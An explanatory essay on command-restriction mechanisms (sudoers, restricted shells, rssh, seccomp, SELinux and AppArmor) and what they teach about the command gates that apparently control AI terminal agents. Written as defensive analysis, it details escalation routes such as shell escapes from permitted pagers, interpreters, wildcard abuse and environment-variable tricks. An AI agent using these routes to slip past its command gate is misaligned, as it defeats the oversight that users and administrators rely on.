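# Lessons from sudoers, restricted shells and mandatory access control for agent command policies

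## What does a command rule do, and which earlier systems used them?

A command rule states which programs a user, or another program, may start on a computer, and often with which arguments and under whose account. Unix administrators have written such rules since around 1980, at first for colleagues who shared a machine and later for server programs that strangers could reach over a network. More recently, developers have begun writing them for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands, and software carries them out. The older rules have a long record of successes and failures. To interpret that record, readers need to know where the computer applies each kind of rule, because a check can use only the information available at that point.

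### From typed text to system calls

Suppose a colleague has to restart nginx, the web server on a shared Linux machine. She types `sudo systemctl restart nginx`. On most Linux systems, systemctl starts and stops services. sudo runs a command under another account, by default root, the superuser account that ordinary file permissions don't restrict.

The shell, a program that reads commands as text and starts other programs accordingly, processes the line first. It splits the line into words, replaces wildcards and variables with what they stand for, opens any file to which the user has redirected output, and searches a list of directories, the PATH, for the program named by the first word. A restricted shell is an ordinary shell with some operations disabled, and it makes its checks at this stage. According to CentOS's *The Restricted Shell*, Bash's restricted mode blocks changing directory,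 altering the PATH, using a slash in a command name, and redirecting output. The user can then run only the programs in directories the administrator chose. Our colleague's line is allowed if sudo is in one of those directories. The words after "sudo" don't affect this check, because the shell just passes them to sudo.

Next the shell starts a process, a running program with its own memory and a user account it acts for. The process receives an argument list, which contains the words of the command, already separated and expanded. Sudo checks this list against its configuration file, sudoers, which specifies the commands each user may run on each machine. According to the file's current manual, Arch Linux's *sudoers*, an entry identifies a program by its full path and may also specify its arguments. If it specifies none, the user may supply any. A sudoers rule can therefore allow `systemctl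 restart nginx` but refuse `systemctl stop nginx`. The restricted shell cannot make this distinction. Once sudo has started systemctl as root, though, it usually has no further control over the program, which in the manual's words "is free to do whatever it pleases".

On its own, a process can only compute in its own memory. To open a file, send a message or start another program, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Seccomp, a Linux facility, filters these calls as they enter the kernel. A seccomp filter can read a call's number and numeric arguments, but when an argument is the memory address of a file name, the filter can read only the address, not the name. It can therefore stop a program from starting any other program (sudo has an option that uses a seccomp filter for this), but it is poorly suited to distinguishing nginx from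 a database.

Further inside the kernel, the code that carries out an operation checks whether the process may perform it on the object in question. Most of these checks are discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file sets who may read, write or execute it and can change the setting at will. A process normally inherits all the privileges of the user who started it, so a user's mail program can do anything to her files that she can, whether or not it needs to. *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications* (Schreuders, McGill and Payne, 2011) starts from this problem. Mandatory access control adds rules that the administrator or vendor sets and that the owner of a file or process cannot relax. SELinux and AppArmor are the two systems of this kind that most Linux users will meet. SELinux decides by labels on processes and files, and AppArmor by file paths. Both can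 take into account the program, the object and the operation, but the command line the user typed is no longer available at this stage.

The program systemctl sends a message to systemd, the process that manages services, and systemd stops the old server and starts a new one. The new server is therefore not a descendant of the colleague's sudo command, and a filter on systemctl would not apply to it. The sudoers rule governed only the start of systemctl. The SELinux or AppArmor rules for nginx apply to the new server for as long as it runs, even if a hostile request takes it over.

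### Permission and authority

Suppose the sudoers file lets the colleague run only this one command, with these exact arguments. That is her permission. Her authority is everything she can bring about by using it, which depends on more than the rule. If she cannot change the server's configuration, her authority is nearly the same as her permission, because she can only take the site down for a moment before it comes back. If she can also edit the configuration, perhaps because she looks after the site, then under the same sudoers file she can decide what the server does when it restarts, and the server does it with its own privileges, not hers.

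In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder asked whether there is any way that a user named O'Hara could access file X. Looking him up in the file's access list isn't enough to answer this. An administrator also has to find out whether O'Hara may change that list, then whether he may change who may change it, and so on up the chain. An administrator reading a list of permitted commands has the same problem, except that the links in the chain are programs, each with its own features.

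Gworek (1985), in *sudo.c (do as root, if permitted to)*, first published sudo by posting its source code and a manual page to Usenet, the discussion network of the time. The program looks up the user's name in a list. If the name is missing, it logs the attempt and prints "Nope." If the entry is the word "all", it runs any command the user requests; otherwise it first looks for the command in the user's own list or permitted directories. The manual page warns that if any permitted command has a shell escape, a way of starting a shell or another program from inside it, the user has access to "all", so even a list with one command may not restrict the user.

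### What the check itself has to satisfy

The standards for judging such mechanisms are older than sudo. In the early 1970s the US Air Force commissioned a study of how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's view that the real danger was a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write programs. Designers of commercial systems had built their controls to contain accidents.

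The panel favoured a *reference monitor* as the remedy. This mechanism checks every reference by a subject (a user or a program) to an object (a file, a device, another program) against a list of what that subject may do. Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. It must always be invoked, so any code for which the check is suspended counts as part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that the first two requirements hold.

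Anderson then applied the requirements to a contemporary system, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would, but programs called the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. If the supervisor itself is treated as the reference monitor, then it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and several penetration exercises had succeeded against it.

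Sudo does poorly on the same test. It leaves what a program does after it starts largely unchecked unless the administrator turns on further options, so it is not always invoked in Anderson's sense. It has also grown much larger. Hackaday's *Interview Inventing the Unix sudo Command* (2014) gives 153 lines for the first public release, while the package page that carries Debian's *A Brief History of Sudo* gives about 114,000 lines of C for a recent version, though that covers the whole package and not just the part that decides whether to allow a command. SELinux and AppArmor come closer to always being invoked, because the kernel runs their checks as part of the operations they cover. But they share that kernel with millions of lines of other code, and a fault in any of it can defeat them. No mechanism in ordinary use on Linux satisfies all three requirements, so it is usually more useful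 to ask which one a given mechanism fails to meet.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles, four of which apply constantly to command rules. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job needs. They justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents, though people sometimes present it purely as a defence against attackers.

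*Fail-safe defaults* means denying access unless a rule permits it. The argument for this is that mistakes are easier to find in a list of permitted things. If something is missing from that list, somebody gets a refusal and complains, which exposes the mistake. An omission from a list of forbidden things allows access, and normal use may never reveal it. The same difference applies to an allowlist, which lists what may run without asking, and a denylist, which lists what may not run at all.

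*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder applied this to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also advised scepticism towards saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since.

*Psychological acceptability* means that the interface must be easy enough for people who write or work under the rules to routinely apply the protection correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder added that a user who must translate what he wants to protect into "a radically different specification language" will make errors.

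Saltzer and Schroeder presented their design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security work while complete mediation had failed to thrive. This is roughly what one would expect, because an administrator can apply least privilege gradually by shortening a list of permissions, whereas complete mediation is a property of the whole system and can't be added with a line in a configuration file.

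### Whom the mechanisms were meant to restrain

Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote sudo around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo to guard against administrators' forgetfulness. Coggeshall told Hackaday that administrators who switched to the root account for one task tended to forget they were still in it and then did harm by mistake. Sudo ran a single command as root and then returned them to their own account, so they had no open root session to forget. By Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, this was not protection, because they excluded features usable only for preventing mistakes.

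Sudo's rules list who may run which commands. When Spencer (1985) posted his version in *An alternative to `asroot'*, he claimed only that it "tries to maintain some control over who runs it". The sample policy in the current manual lets an operator account run backups, kill processes, manage printing and shut the machine down. It also lets a group of secretaries manage printers and add or remove users. The organisation employs these people, largely trusts them, and can use the log to hold them to account afterwards.

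The restricted shell was meant for a different kind of user, someone closer to a guest, who should be able to run a few commands but not use the machine generally. According to O'Reilly's *Restricted Shells*, the Bourne shell of Version 7 Unix already had an undocumented restricted mode. Mandatory access control on Linux shifted the focus from users to programs. Schreuders and colleagues write that SELinux, in its usual configuration, locks down system services and leaves most of what ordinary users run unconfined. A web server, for example, is restricted because an attacker may one day control it.

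| Date | Mechanism | Whom or what it was chiefly meant to restrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Restricted mode of the Version 7 Bourne shell | A guest, or a user who needs only a few commands |
| About 1980 | First sudo, at Buffalo | An administrator's own slips |
| 1985 | Sudo with its list of users and commands, on Usenet | A trusted colleague with limited duties |
| 1991 | New version of sudo with a richer sudoers format | The same colleague, in more detail |
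| 2000 | SubDomain, later renamed AppArmor | A program that an attacker has taken over |
| By 2001 | SELinux, from the US National Security Agency | The same, above all system services |
| 2005 | Seccomp, with a small fixed set of permitted calls | Untrusted code that only needs to compute |
| 2012 | Seccomp with programmable filters | A program that handles data from strangers |

Each successive row of the table assumes a less trusted party and places the check deeper in the system. A colleague whose command is refused will probably ask about it. An attacker inside a server will try everything the machine offers, so a rule about the wording of commands is of little use against him. Administrators have also often relied on a mechanism built for one of these parties to restrain another.

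### The command gate of an agent

When an agent restarts the web server, the model produces a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or command with given arguments. The harness, the software around the model, receives the request, and a command gate compares it with rules before anything starts. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the pattern that terminal agents share, though products differ in detail. The gate checks the denylist first and refuses any command that matches, whatever the other rules permit. A command that matches the allowlist runs. Everything else goes to an evaluator, normally the user and in some products a second language model. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for this last kind of rule, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. Users can typically edit both lists, and sometimes add a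 command while the agent is working to avoid being asked about it again. The gate matches the text of the command before the shell has run it, so when it checks `sudo systemctl restart nginx`, every step from the shell's parsing to the message to systemd has yet to happen.

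## Why does a sudoers rule for one program often permit much more?

Sudo checks a command after the shell has processed it, so an administrator can specify precisely how a program starts. Most problems with sudoers come from what the program can then do as root.

### The parts of a rule

Suppose the colleague who restarts nginx also has to read its error log, which only root may open. Her account is `dana`, the machine is `www`, and the administrator adds this line to the sudoers file:

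`dana www = (root) NOPASSWD: /usr/bin/less /var/log/nginx/error.log`

| Part of the rule | What it fixes | What else could stand there |
|---|---|---|
| `dana` | The user who types the command | A group, or a named list of users |
| `www` | The machine on which the rule applies | A list of machines, a network, or `ALL` |
| `(root)` | The account under which the program runs | Other accounts; if the part is missing, sudo assumes root |
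| `NOPASSWD:` | A tag: dana need not enter her password | Other tags, such as `NOEXEC`, which stops the program from starting others |
| `/usr/bin/less` | The program, by its full path | A directory, which permits every file directly inside it |
| `/var/log/nginx/error.log` | The arguments dana must give | Nothing, which permits any arguments, or `""`, which permits none |

When dana types the command, sudo looks for entries that match the user, machine, target account and command. According to the current sudo manual, if several entries match, sudo uses the last one, even if it isn't the most specific.

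The order of entries therefore matters. In 2004 an administrator asked how to discourage colleagues, who could already run anything as root, from starting commands inside the editor vi. Sudo's maintainer, Miller (2004), suggested `poweruser ALL = ALL, NOEXEC:/usr/bin/vi`. Both entries match a request for vi, and the restricted one applies because it comes last. In the reverse order, `NOEXEC` would apply to every command, because a tag carries over to later commands in the same list unless the opposite tag cancels it.

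Rule order also matters across files. Sudo can load rules from a directory, and it reads the files in alphabetical order, so a file called `1_whoops` (the manual's example) loads after `10_second`. A badly chosen file name can therefore change which rule applies. Order does less harm in the agent gates described above, where a denylist match is final.

### Working out the authority

Dana's rule looks like permission to read one file, but it lets her read and change everything on the machine. The rule runs less as root. less is a pager, a program that shows text one screen at a time, and it has commands for opening another file and for starting a shell, which also runs as root. Dana gets this access even though sudo checked her command correctly and she typed exactly what the rule permits.

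Besides pagers, sudo's manual lists shells, editors, mail programs and terminal programs as common sources of shell escapes. An interpreter needs no shell escape, because its purpose is to execute the instructions it is given. Package tools often behave like interpreters, since a package can contain scripts that the tool runs as root during installation. Some programs never start other programs but can write to any file. If one of them runs as root, its user can overwrite the sudoers file and give herself permission to run any command.

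To find out what a set of rules really allows, an administrator can begin with the permitted commands and add every program they can start and every file they can change. He then adds whatever those programs and files make possible, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The result is the user's authority. Suppose dana has these five entries, all as root:

| Permitted command | Programs it lets her start | Files it lets her change |
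|---|---|---|
| `tail` with one log file named | None | None |
| `df` without arguments, to show free disk space | None | None |
| `systemctl restart nginx` | nginx, with its present configuration | None of her choosing |
| `sudoedit /etc/motd`, to edit the notice users see at login | None as root | That notice |
| `python3` with any arguments | Any | Any |

With the first four entries, dana can read a log, see how full the disk is, briefly interrupt the website and change a notice. A second round adds nothing. Adding `python3` gives her every program and every file in the first round, so deleting the other four entries would not reduce what she can do. An administrator who reviews the list line by line and finds four of the five entries harmless still knows almost nothing about what the whole list permits.

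A rule can give a user access to an interpreter that it does not list. For example, `man` normally displays manual pages through a pager, from which the user may be able to start a shell. A permitted program can also extend a user's access by changing accounts or files. In the sudo manual's sample policy, secretaries may run `adduser` with any arguments, and members of the group `wheel` may run any command as any user. On a system where `adduser` can put an account into a group, a secretary could create an administrator by adding an account to `wheel`. The sample's operator account, meant for "simple maintenance", may run `restore`, which writes files from a backup, with any arguments. The developers admit that some of their examples are contrived, and an organisation may well trust its secretaries this far, but someone who read only the `adduser` rule or the `restore` rule would underestimate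 what it permits.

### Why a better matcher would not solve this

No method can determine, for every program, whether running it would lead to a shell, so sudo can't reliably catch such commands by examining them more cleverly. Suppose such a method existed. Take any program that doesn't itself start a shell, and write a script that runs the program and starts a shell once it finishes. The script reaches the shell only if the program finishes, so we could use the method to determine whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work on what machines can compute rules out a general method for that.

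The proof still allows judgments about particular programs. Someone who knows tail can be confident about what it does with one named file. For most larger programs, though, a practical difficulty arises well before the theoretical one, because the name and arguments omit much of what determines the program's behaviour, such as the text of a script, the settings in a configuration file or the keys that dana will press once less is running.

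A sudoers rule that names a program and its arguments does not cover environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the one that started it and that can change how it behaves. By default, sudo gives the command a new, minimal environment and adds only variables that the administrator has approved. An administrator can instead let through everything except a list of forbidden variables, but sudo's developers advise against this because nobody can list all the dangerous ones. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults, applied to an input that most people who write sudoers rules never see.

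### Exclusions, wildcards and paths

An exclamation mark in a sudoers rule excludes a command. One example in the manual lets a user called bill run everything except su, which switches to another account, and a list of shells. The manual explains that bill can still get a shell by copying one to a name the rule doesn't exclude or by starting one from an editor, and it calls such restrictions "advisory at best". Copying a shell wouldn't help him if the rule listed only the programs he may run, because the copy wouldn't be on the list.

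Bradshaw (2014), in *SUDO & noexec*, gave the general reason on sudo's mailing list: to block interactive shells and nothing else, a system would have to know every path where a shell might be, and there is no limit to the number of such paths. He thought a list of programs that may start others would be "less intractable".

Exclusions work better when they remove one value from the arguments of one program, but even these are easy to get wrong, and sudo's developers needed several attempts at one. Their manual has long included a sample rule that lets a user named pete change anyone's password except root's. In the March 2013 version, they excluded the single argument `root` and noted their assumption that the passwd program takes only one user name. The current manual excludes any arguments that contain "root", but the developers acknowledge that on some systems pete can still add options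 after the name. Elsewhere in the same manual, they solve the problem with a regular expression, a more exact notation for text patterns, and write that wildcards cannot express such a rule safely.

Wildcards in a command's arguments can permit more than intended because sudo joins all the arguments into one string before comparing them, and an asterisk in that string matches spaces and slashes too. The manual's example is a rule that lets operators print system logs, `/bin/cat /var/log/messages*`. The asterisk is meant to cover older logs, whose names end in a number, but the rule also permits a command that names a second file anywhere on the machine, including the one that holds the users' password hashes. In the program's path, by contrast, an asterisk doesn't match a slash.

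Administrators also misunderstand how sudo separates a command from its arguments. A user on the mailing list expected that a space and an asterisk after a script's name would require at least one argument, but the script ran without any. Miller (2023) explained in *A question on the same formatted glob, working differently between users* that sudo matches the command and its arguments as separate strings. Since version 1.9.10, administrators can write regular expressions instead, and one that forbids spaces limits the log rule to a single file. For anything complicated, the developers recommend processing the arguments outside the sudoers file.

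It is hard to say how common such mistakes are. In *Sudo and its alternatives*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, mchouque (2024) describes becoming root many times through wildcard rules whose writers thought they were writing regular expressions. This is one person's experience, and we can't tell from it how many sudoers files were sound. Outsiders would struggle to count properly, because by default only root and one group can read the file.

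The remaining warning is that a rule identifies a program by its path, so sudo runs whatever program is at that path. If the user can change the file, or replace it because she can write to its directory, she can choose what runs as root. An administrator can guard against this by giving the rule a digest, a short value computed from the file's contents. Sudo then refuses to run the file if its contents no longer match the digest. The manual's sample policy includes a digest for a backup script because the operator can write to the script's directory.

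Digests need maintenance, since every legitimate update to the program breaks the rule until somebody computes a new value. They also leave a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because a user who can write to the program file itself may be able to replace it after sudo has computed the digest and before the program starts. If the user can write only to the directory containing the program, sudo can avoid the fault on systems that let it execute the file it has already opened.

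### Keeping the program from starting others

The `NOEXEC` tag lets the permitted program run but prevents it from starting other programs. Sudo originally did this by loading a library ahead of the standard one, so that the usual functions for starting programs failed. According to the sudo 1.8.8 manual, this had no effect on programs built with their own copies of those functions. On Linux, sudo now uses a seccomp filter instead, so the kernel blocks attempts to start another program, whichever functions the permitted program uses.

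With NOEXEC on her rule, dana could no longer get a shell from less, but she could still use it to open other files as root. The tag only stops a program from starting other programs, and the developers caution that a program running as root can do plenty of damage by changing or overwriting files.

NOEXEC also breaks programs that have good reasons to start others, as Miller (2004) warned in *"noexec" flag* when the feature was in testing. Noodén (2013) reported such a case to Ubuntu as a bug in *NOEXEC / sudo man*. He had put the tag on every command a user could run. Vi worked, but man stopped with an error because it couldn't start its pager. Noodén thought man should be allowed to work as vi was. But sudo was applying the tag as designed, and it could not distinguish a harmless pager from a harmful one.

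Administrators prefer to apply NOEXEC only to programs known to have shell escapes, and the manual gave an example that listed three pagers by name. In August 2013, Michael W. Lucas pointed out that this example appears to have the same weakness as exclusion (Lucas 2013, *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*). A user who may run anything can copy a pager to a new location, and the copy isn't on the list. Lucas asked whether the only safe course was to make NOEXEC the default for all commands and list the few that may start other commands.

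His objection holds for the user he described, who could run everything through sudo. A user with permission for only three pagers at fixed paths cannot run a copy through sudo, so the tag does restrain her. The manual of March 2013 gave the example without a caveat. By version 1.8.8, released later that year, the developers had added that the setting won't effectively constrain users who may run all commands. Miller's rule for vi has the same limit, but it suited its purpose, which was to change a habit. A rule people can evade may be good enough for that, and the administrator who asked for it said he knew his colleagues could get round it.

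### Checking what the program starts

A more selective approach is to check each program that the permitted one tries to start. Miller announced something like this in 2004 for certain operating systems, but ten years later an administrator was still asking how to block interactive shells while letting applications run the programs they need. Miller (2014) replied that sudo couldn't yet do this. The permitted program would have to call back to a running sudo process each time it tried to start another, and the administrator would have to permit every such command in the sudoers file.

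When the questioner asked whether that list should name what is permitted or forbidden, Bradshaw replied that it had to be an allowlist unless sudo made further checks. At the least, sudo would have to confirm that the user couldn't write to any part of the program's path. Otherwise the user could put a link to a shell there under a harmless-looking name.

Sudo added the feature in 2021 and called it intercept mode. Version 1.9.8 could already log the commands started by a program running under sudo, and *Sudo 1.9.8: intercepting commands* (Sudo, 2021) presented intercept mode as the next step, which can stop those commands from running. When the permitted program tries to start another, sudo checks the new command against the sudoers rules as though the user had typed it, then allows or refuses it.

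Sudo can do this in two ways, each with gaps. It can replace the library functions that start programs, which again misses programs built with their own copies. On Linux it can instead use seccomp and the kernel's debugging interface to stop the process at the system call. This catches those programs too, but debuggers don't work under it, and according to the current manual it doesn't yet catch one less common system call for starting programs.

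Intercept mode also reintroduces the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A user who can run arbitrary code may be able to change a command's arguments after sudo has approved them. Since version 1.9.12, the Linux method has checked the arguments again just before the new program starts, but the library method has no second check.

Intercept mode slows down shell scripts that start many programs, and some software doesn't work under it at all. The more important limit is that a shell can do a lot without starting another program. It can run built-in commands and read and write files itself, and intercept mode doesn't detect any of this. Mediation is therefore still incomplete, because sudo checks every program that starts but not what each one does afterwards.

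### Taking root away from the program

For editing, sudo has a solution that doesn't depend on catching shell escapes. A rule such as `operator ALL = sudoedit /etc/motd` lets the operator edit that one file with any editor. Sudo makes a temporary copy, runs the editor as the operator, and writes the result back as root when the editor closes. A shell started from inside the editor therefore has only the operator's ordinary privileges. In *Possible to assign NOEXEC for all users for certain commands*, Miller (2004) preferred sudoedit to putting NOEXEC on vi.

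Sudoedit helps only with editors, and the file must be safe from substitution. If dana can write to the file's directory, she may be able to replace the file with a link to another one, which sudo would then edit as root. Since version 1.8.16, from about 2016, sudo has by default refused to edit files in directories the user can write to. Permission to edit a notice lets dana change only that notice, but permission to edit the sudoers file, or a script that root runs every night, amounts to full control of the machine, whichever editor she uses.

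The other fix that avoids a general-purpose program is for the administrator to write a short wrapper script that does one job, such as printing the last hundred lines of an nginx log the user picks from a fixed set. The administrator then permits only that script. The script can reject anything unexpected with ordinary program logic, which is easier to read and test than a sudoers pattern.

But the script runs as root and handles input from the user it is meant to restrict, so it becomes part of the security apparatus in Anderson's sense. If she can edit it, or if it passes her text unchecked to a shell, the administrator has only moved the fault from the sudoers file to the script. Somebody also has to write and maintain a script for each job, which is reasonable for a few routine tasks but soon becomes a burden for a colleague whose work changes every day.

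### Faults in sudo's own code

In all the cases so far, sudo correctly followed its configuration. But sudo has also had faults of its own, which attackers could exploit even when the administrator had made no mistake. Three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, show how these faults differ.

- In CVE-2019-14287, sudo mishandled an invalid numeric user ID. If a rule let someone run commands as any account except root, that person could run them as root as well.
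- In CVE-2021-3156, an error in processing the command line let sudo write past the end of an area of memory. Any local user could become root, even one whom the sudoers file didn't mention.
- In CVE-2025-32462, sudo accepted an option meant for listing a user's privileges on another machine when it was running commands too. A rule written for one machine could therefore take effect on a different one.

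The 2019 fault affected only rules containing an exclusion, and the 2025 fault affected only rules limited to other machines. The exposed sites were therefore those that had used the more elaborate features of the language to be careful. Updating sudo fixes faults like these, but it can't fix dana's rule for `less`, because nothing in the rule shows that the administrator meant something narrower.

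Memory errors like the one in 2021 are a main reason for sudo-rs, a new version of sudo written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent them. Rust doesn't prevent mistaken rules, and it wouldn't have prevented the other two faults, which were logic errors. But according to its manual, *SUDOERS(5)*, sudo-rs also accepts only a subset of the original rule format. It doesn't support wildcards in arguments, because these were usually a sign of misconfiguration.

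sudo-rs' *README.md* for version 0.2.5 illustrates the decision with a rule meant to let an operator delete text files. Under the original sudo, the same rule also lets the operator delete whole directories, provided the command ends in the right letters. Sudo-rs permits neither.

The grammar in the manual also has no regular expressions, digests or intercept tag, and an administrator cannot turn off the minimal environment. Some of these omissions prevent mistakes, but others remove ways to correct them. If an argument has to vary, the administrator must list each permitted value or write a wrapper script. Version 0.2.5 also lacked sudoedit and NOEXEC, but later versions have both.

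These choices now affect many ordinary users because Ubuntu, one of the most widely used Linux distributions, made sudo-rs its default in version 25.10, released in October 2025. Ubuntu's *System utility replacements* lists the main differences from the original sudo for people upgrading to that release or to 26.04.

Sudo-rs can also attach an AppArmor profile (a set of rules for one program) to a sudoers entry, if it was built with AppArmor support. For dana's rule, a suitable profile could let `less` read the error log and nothing else of value, whatever she typed into it.

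## Why did restricted shells not hold as a security boundary?

According to O'Reilly's *System Security Features*, a restricted shell is meant to limit a user's ability to move around the machine and write files, usually on a guest account. Some administrators expected more of it and used it to contain people they didn't trust.

### What the restricted mode removes

Bash, the usual shell on Linux, enters restricted mode when it starts under the name `rbash` or with a particular option. The copy of the Bash manual on the Paul Scherrer Institute's Git server lists fifteen things a user cannot do in this mode. It gives no reason for most of these restrictions, but their purpose is usually clear from what the blocked operation does.

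| What restricted Bash disables | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Changing directory | Keeps the user where the administrator put her |
| Setting `PATH` | Stops her adding a directory of other programs |
| Command names that contain a slash | Stops her naming a program by its location, which would bypass the PATH |
| Redirecting output | Stops her creating or overwriting files through the shell |
| Setting `SHELL`, `ENV` or `BASH_ENV` | Stops her choosing which shell other programs start, or which file a new shell runs first |
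| Setting `HISTFILE`, or giving the history command a file name with a slash | Stops her using the record of past commands to reach other files |
| Some uses of the built-in commands `.`, `hash` and `command` | Closes other ways to run something outside the PATH |
| Taking functions or shell options from the environment at start-up | Stops her changing how the shell behaves before the session begins |
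| Replacing the shell with another command | Stops her leaving the restricted shell behind |
| Loading, deleting or re-enabling built-in commands | Stops her adding code to the shell or restoring what the administrator turned off |
| Turning restricted mode off | Keeps the other restrictions in place |

These restrictions apply only to the shell. The ban on slashes, for example, covers a command's name but not its arguments. The university notes *Additional Security Features in SunOS 5.X* give the example of a program that prints files. A user who is allowed to run it can print any file her account can read, wherever the file is.

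Bash also starts enforcing the restrictions late, after it has run its start-up files at login. These files contain ordinary shell commands. They have to run first because the administrator uses one to set the PATH and choose the user's directory, both of which restricted mode would block. Paul, in *Restricted shell (was Re: rsh environment)*, quoted an older manual's statement that whoever writes the start-up file has complete control over the user's actions. A user who can write to that file has this control herself from her next login.

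Making the user's start-up file read-only isn't enough if the user can write to its directory, as with the programs in a sudoers rule. On AIX, IBM's version of Unix, the administrator must also know how the shell starts. According to IBM, a shell started with the restricting option applies the restrictions to the start-up file too, but one started under a special name works slightly differently.

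### Ways out

Users most often escape a restricted shell through a permitted program that has a shell escape. As with `less` under sudo, the restricted shell works correctly but does not control what the program starts. According to a contributor to the Usenet thread *Restricted shell (was Re: rsh environment)*, the version in System V Release 3, a commercial Unix of the 1980s, also restricted any shell that a permitted program started through the usual library functions. The same contributor thought the real problem was how many uses the standard Unix tools have. If an administrator withholds the program for printing files, an editor or a copying tool can do the same job.

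Environment variables let a user influence programs that have no shell escape. `PAGER` and `VISUAL`, for example, set which pager or editor other programs start. Bash protects a few variables, and according to its manual, administrators should clear any others that change how commands behave. The list depends on which programs the user may run, so the administrator has to work it out.

When a permitted command is a shell script, Bash deliberately starts a second shell to run it with the restrictions off. Presumably this lets an administrator give guests a script that does something they couldn't do themselves. But if a guest can put her own script in a directory on the PATH, she can use the whole shell language again. The manual advises against letting the restricted shell run scripts and recommends leaving the guest in a directory she can't write to. That directory also shouldn't contain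 symbolic links (files that point to other files elsewhere), since she could use them to bypass the restrictions on writing.

Even with every external program removed, users could still have read files through the shell itself. In *Restricted shell isn't!*, Schwartz recalled an article about a test in which the shell's built-in commands were enough to read any public file on the system. As he remembered it, the article concluded that nothing as powerful as the shell's language can be restricted enough for such a setting and still be useful. He called this "a very bad paraphrase", so it is weak evidence of what the article claimed. The Bash manual does support the technical point, because its list of restrictions includes output redirection but not ordinary input redirection.

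### What Unix programmers made of it

In 1984, F. T. Grampp and R. H. Morris of Bell Laboratories, where Unix originated, published an article on Unix security. They thought restricted shells were useful for reducing accidents among data-entry clerks, but that using one to contain an intruder was "rash" because most were "about as restrictive as childproof bottle caps". AT&T Bell Laboratories' *UNIX System Readings and Applications Volume II* (1987) reprints the article.

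Usenet users argued for and against the security of restricted shells that July. In *Is the restricted shell really secure?*, McFerrin (1984) argued that a restricted shell could be secure if the administrator followed certain guidelines. The PATH should contain only a directory of approved commands, the user should have no access to that directory, and the start-up file should fix the important variables. Each approved command should also check its own arguments.

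Henry Spencer (1984), replying in the same thread, relayed a remark by Dennis Ritchie, co-creator of Unix. Ritchie had said, roughly, that nobody could build a secure restricted shell by taking things out of the regular one, and added, "Every one of those I've seen, I've broken." The remark is second-hand and Spencer gave no details of the break-ins, but McFerrin's guidelines lend it some support. Standard Unix programs don't check their arguments on behalf of a restricted shell, so an administrator who followed the guidelines would have had to write or wrap every command. Most of the protection would then come from those commands rather than from the shell.

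Freeman's *Restricted shells (or how to keep awake at night)* describes a restricted shell at the University of Toronto that had drifted back towards the regular shell until it blocked little except absolute paths. By then it needed almost no maintenance. The site had seen no security problems in over eighteen months. That is limited evidence from one university, but Freeman credited good passwords and elementary precautions, which he preferred to "the illusion of a restricted shell".

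Bash's developers now say much the same in the GNU Bash manual: "The restricted shell mode is only one component of a useful restricted environment." They add that modern systems have more secure ways to build one, such as jails, zones and containers, in which the kernel gives a group of processes its own limited view of the machine. O'Reilly's quick reference reports that few people use restricted shells because they are hard to set up correctly.

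### The case of rssh

An account that an outside firm uses only to deliver files to a server doesn't need a shell language. Derek Martin's program rssh was for accounts like this that log in over SSH, the standard protocol for encrypted remote access. According to *sshd*, OpenBSD's manual for the widely used OpenSSH server, when an SSH client asks for a command, the server passes the request to the account's login shell. An administrator can therefore replace the shell with a small program that examines every request. Rssh ran a request only if it was for one of a few copying programs, at first mainly scp and sftp and later also rsync, rdist, cvs and svnserve.

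Rssh removed the shell language and left only the permitted programs, but those programs were enough to cause security problems. Rssh's security notes, in a copy that NetApp distributes, list many precautions for administrators. For example, users must not own their home directories, because they could use sftp to change the permissions. Later, Henrik Erkkonen found that a user could bypass rssh by manipulating environment variables. Martin, who maintained rssh, wrote in an announcement reproduced by Vulners that he had found no satisfactory easy fix, that a proper one would take more work than he wanted to do, and that he had no interest in maintaining the project.

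Early in 2019, Muehlenhoff (2019) reported in *Debian Security Advisory DSA-4377-1* that the security team of the research network ESnet had found that rssh did not validate scp requests properly, so a user could bypass the restriction. A week later, CIRCL's *CVE-2019-3464* (2019) recorded another fault in the environment variables that rssh let through to rsync.

Russ Allbery, who maintained the Debian package of rssh, wrote patches for the scp and rsync faults. While he was writing them, another user told him that rssh had never checked arguments when it ran a command inside a chroot, a directory that the process sees as the whole file system. Allbery (2019), in *Re: rssh Vulnerability*, was "not at all convinced" that he had found every way around the restrictions, and thought one probably remained through cvs because it has so many functions.

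His stricter checks then blocked legitimate work. According to Debian's *Change logs for rssh source package in Sid* (2019), the first version stopped users from copying several files at once, so he studied how scp reads its command line and relaxed the check. He soon had to change the check again because a common SSH library wrote the same options in a slightly different form.

All these faults arose because rssh had to predict, from a command line and some environment variables, whether a large third-party program would start another program. It needed its own copy of each program's rules for reading options, and the copy went out of date whenever the program changed. Martin (2019), in the same exchange, wrote that problems kept appearing as the operating system, OpenSSH and the copying tools evolved. He had made things worse by agreeing to support cvs and rsync when, in his words, he "should've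 known better". Users had asked for many more programs, nearly all of which he considered impossible to secure. He wrote that people with serious security needs should from then on consider rssh "insecurable, and unmaintained".

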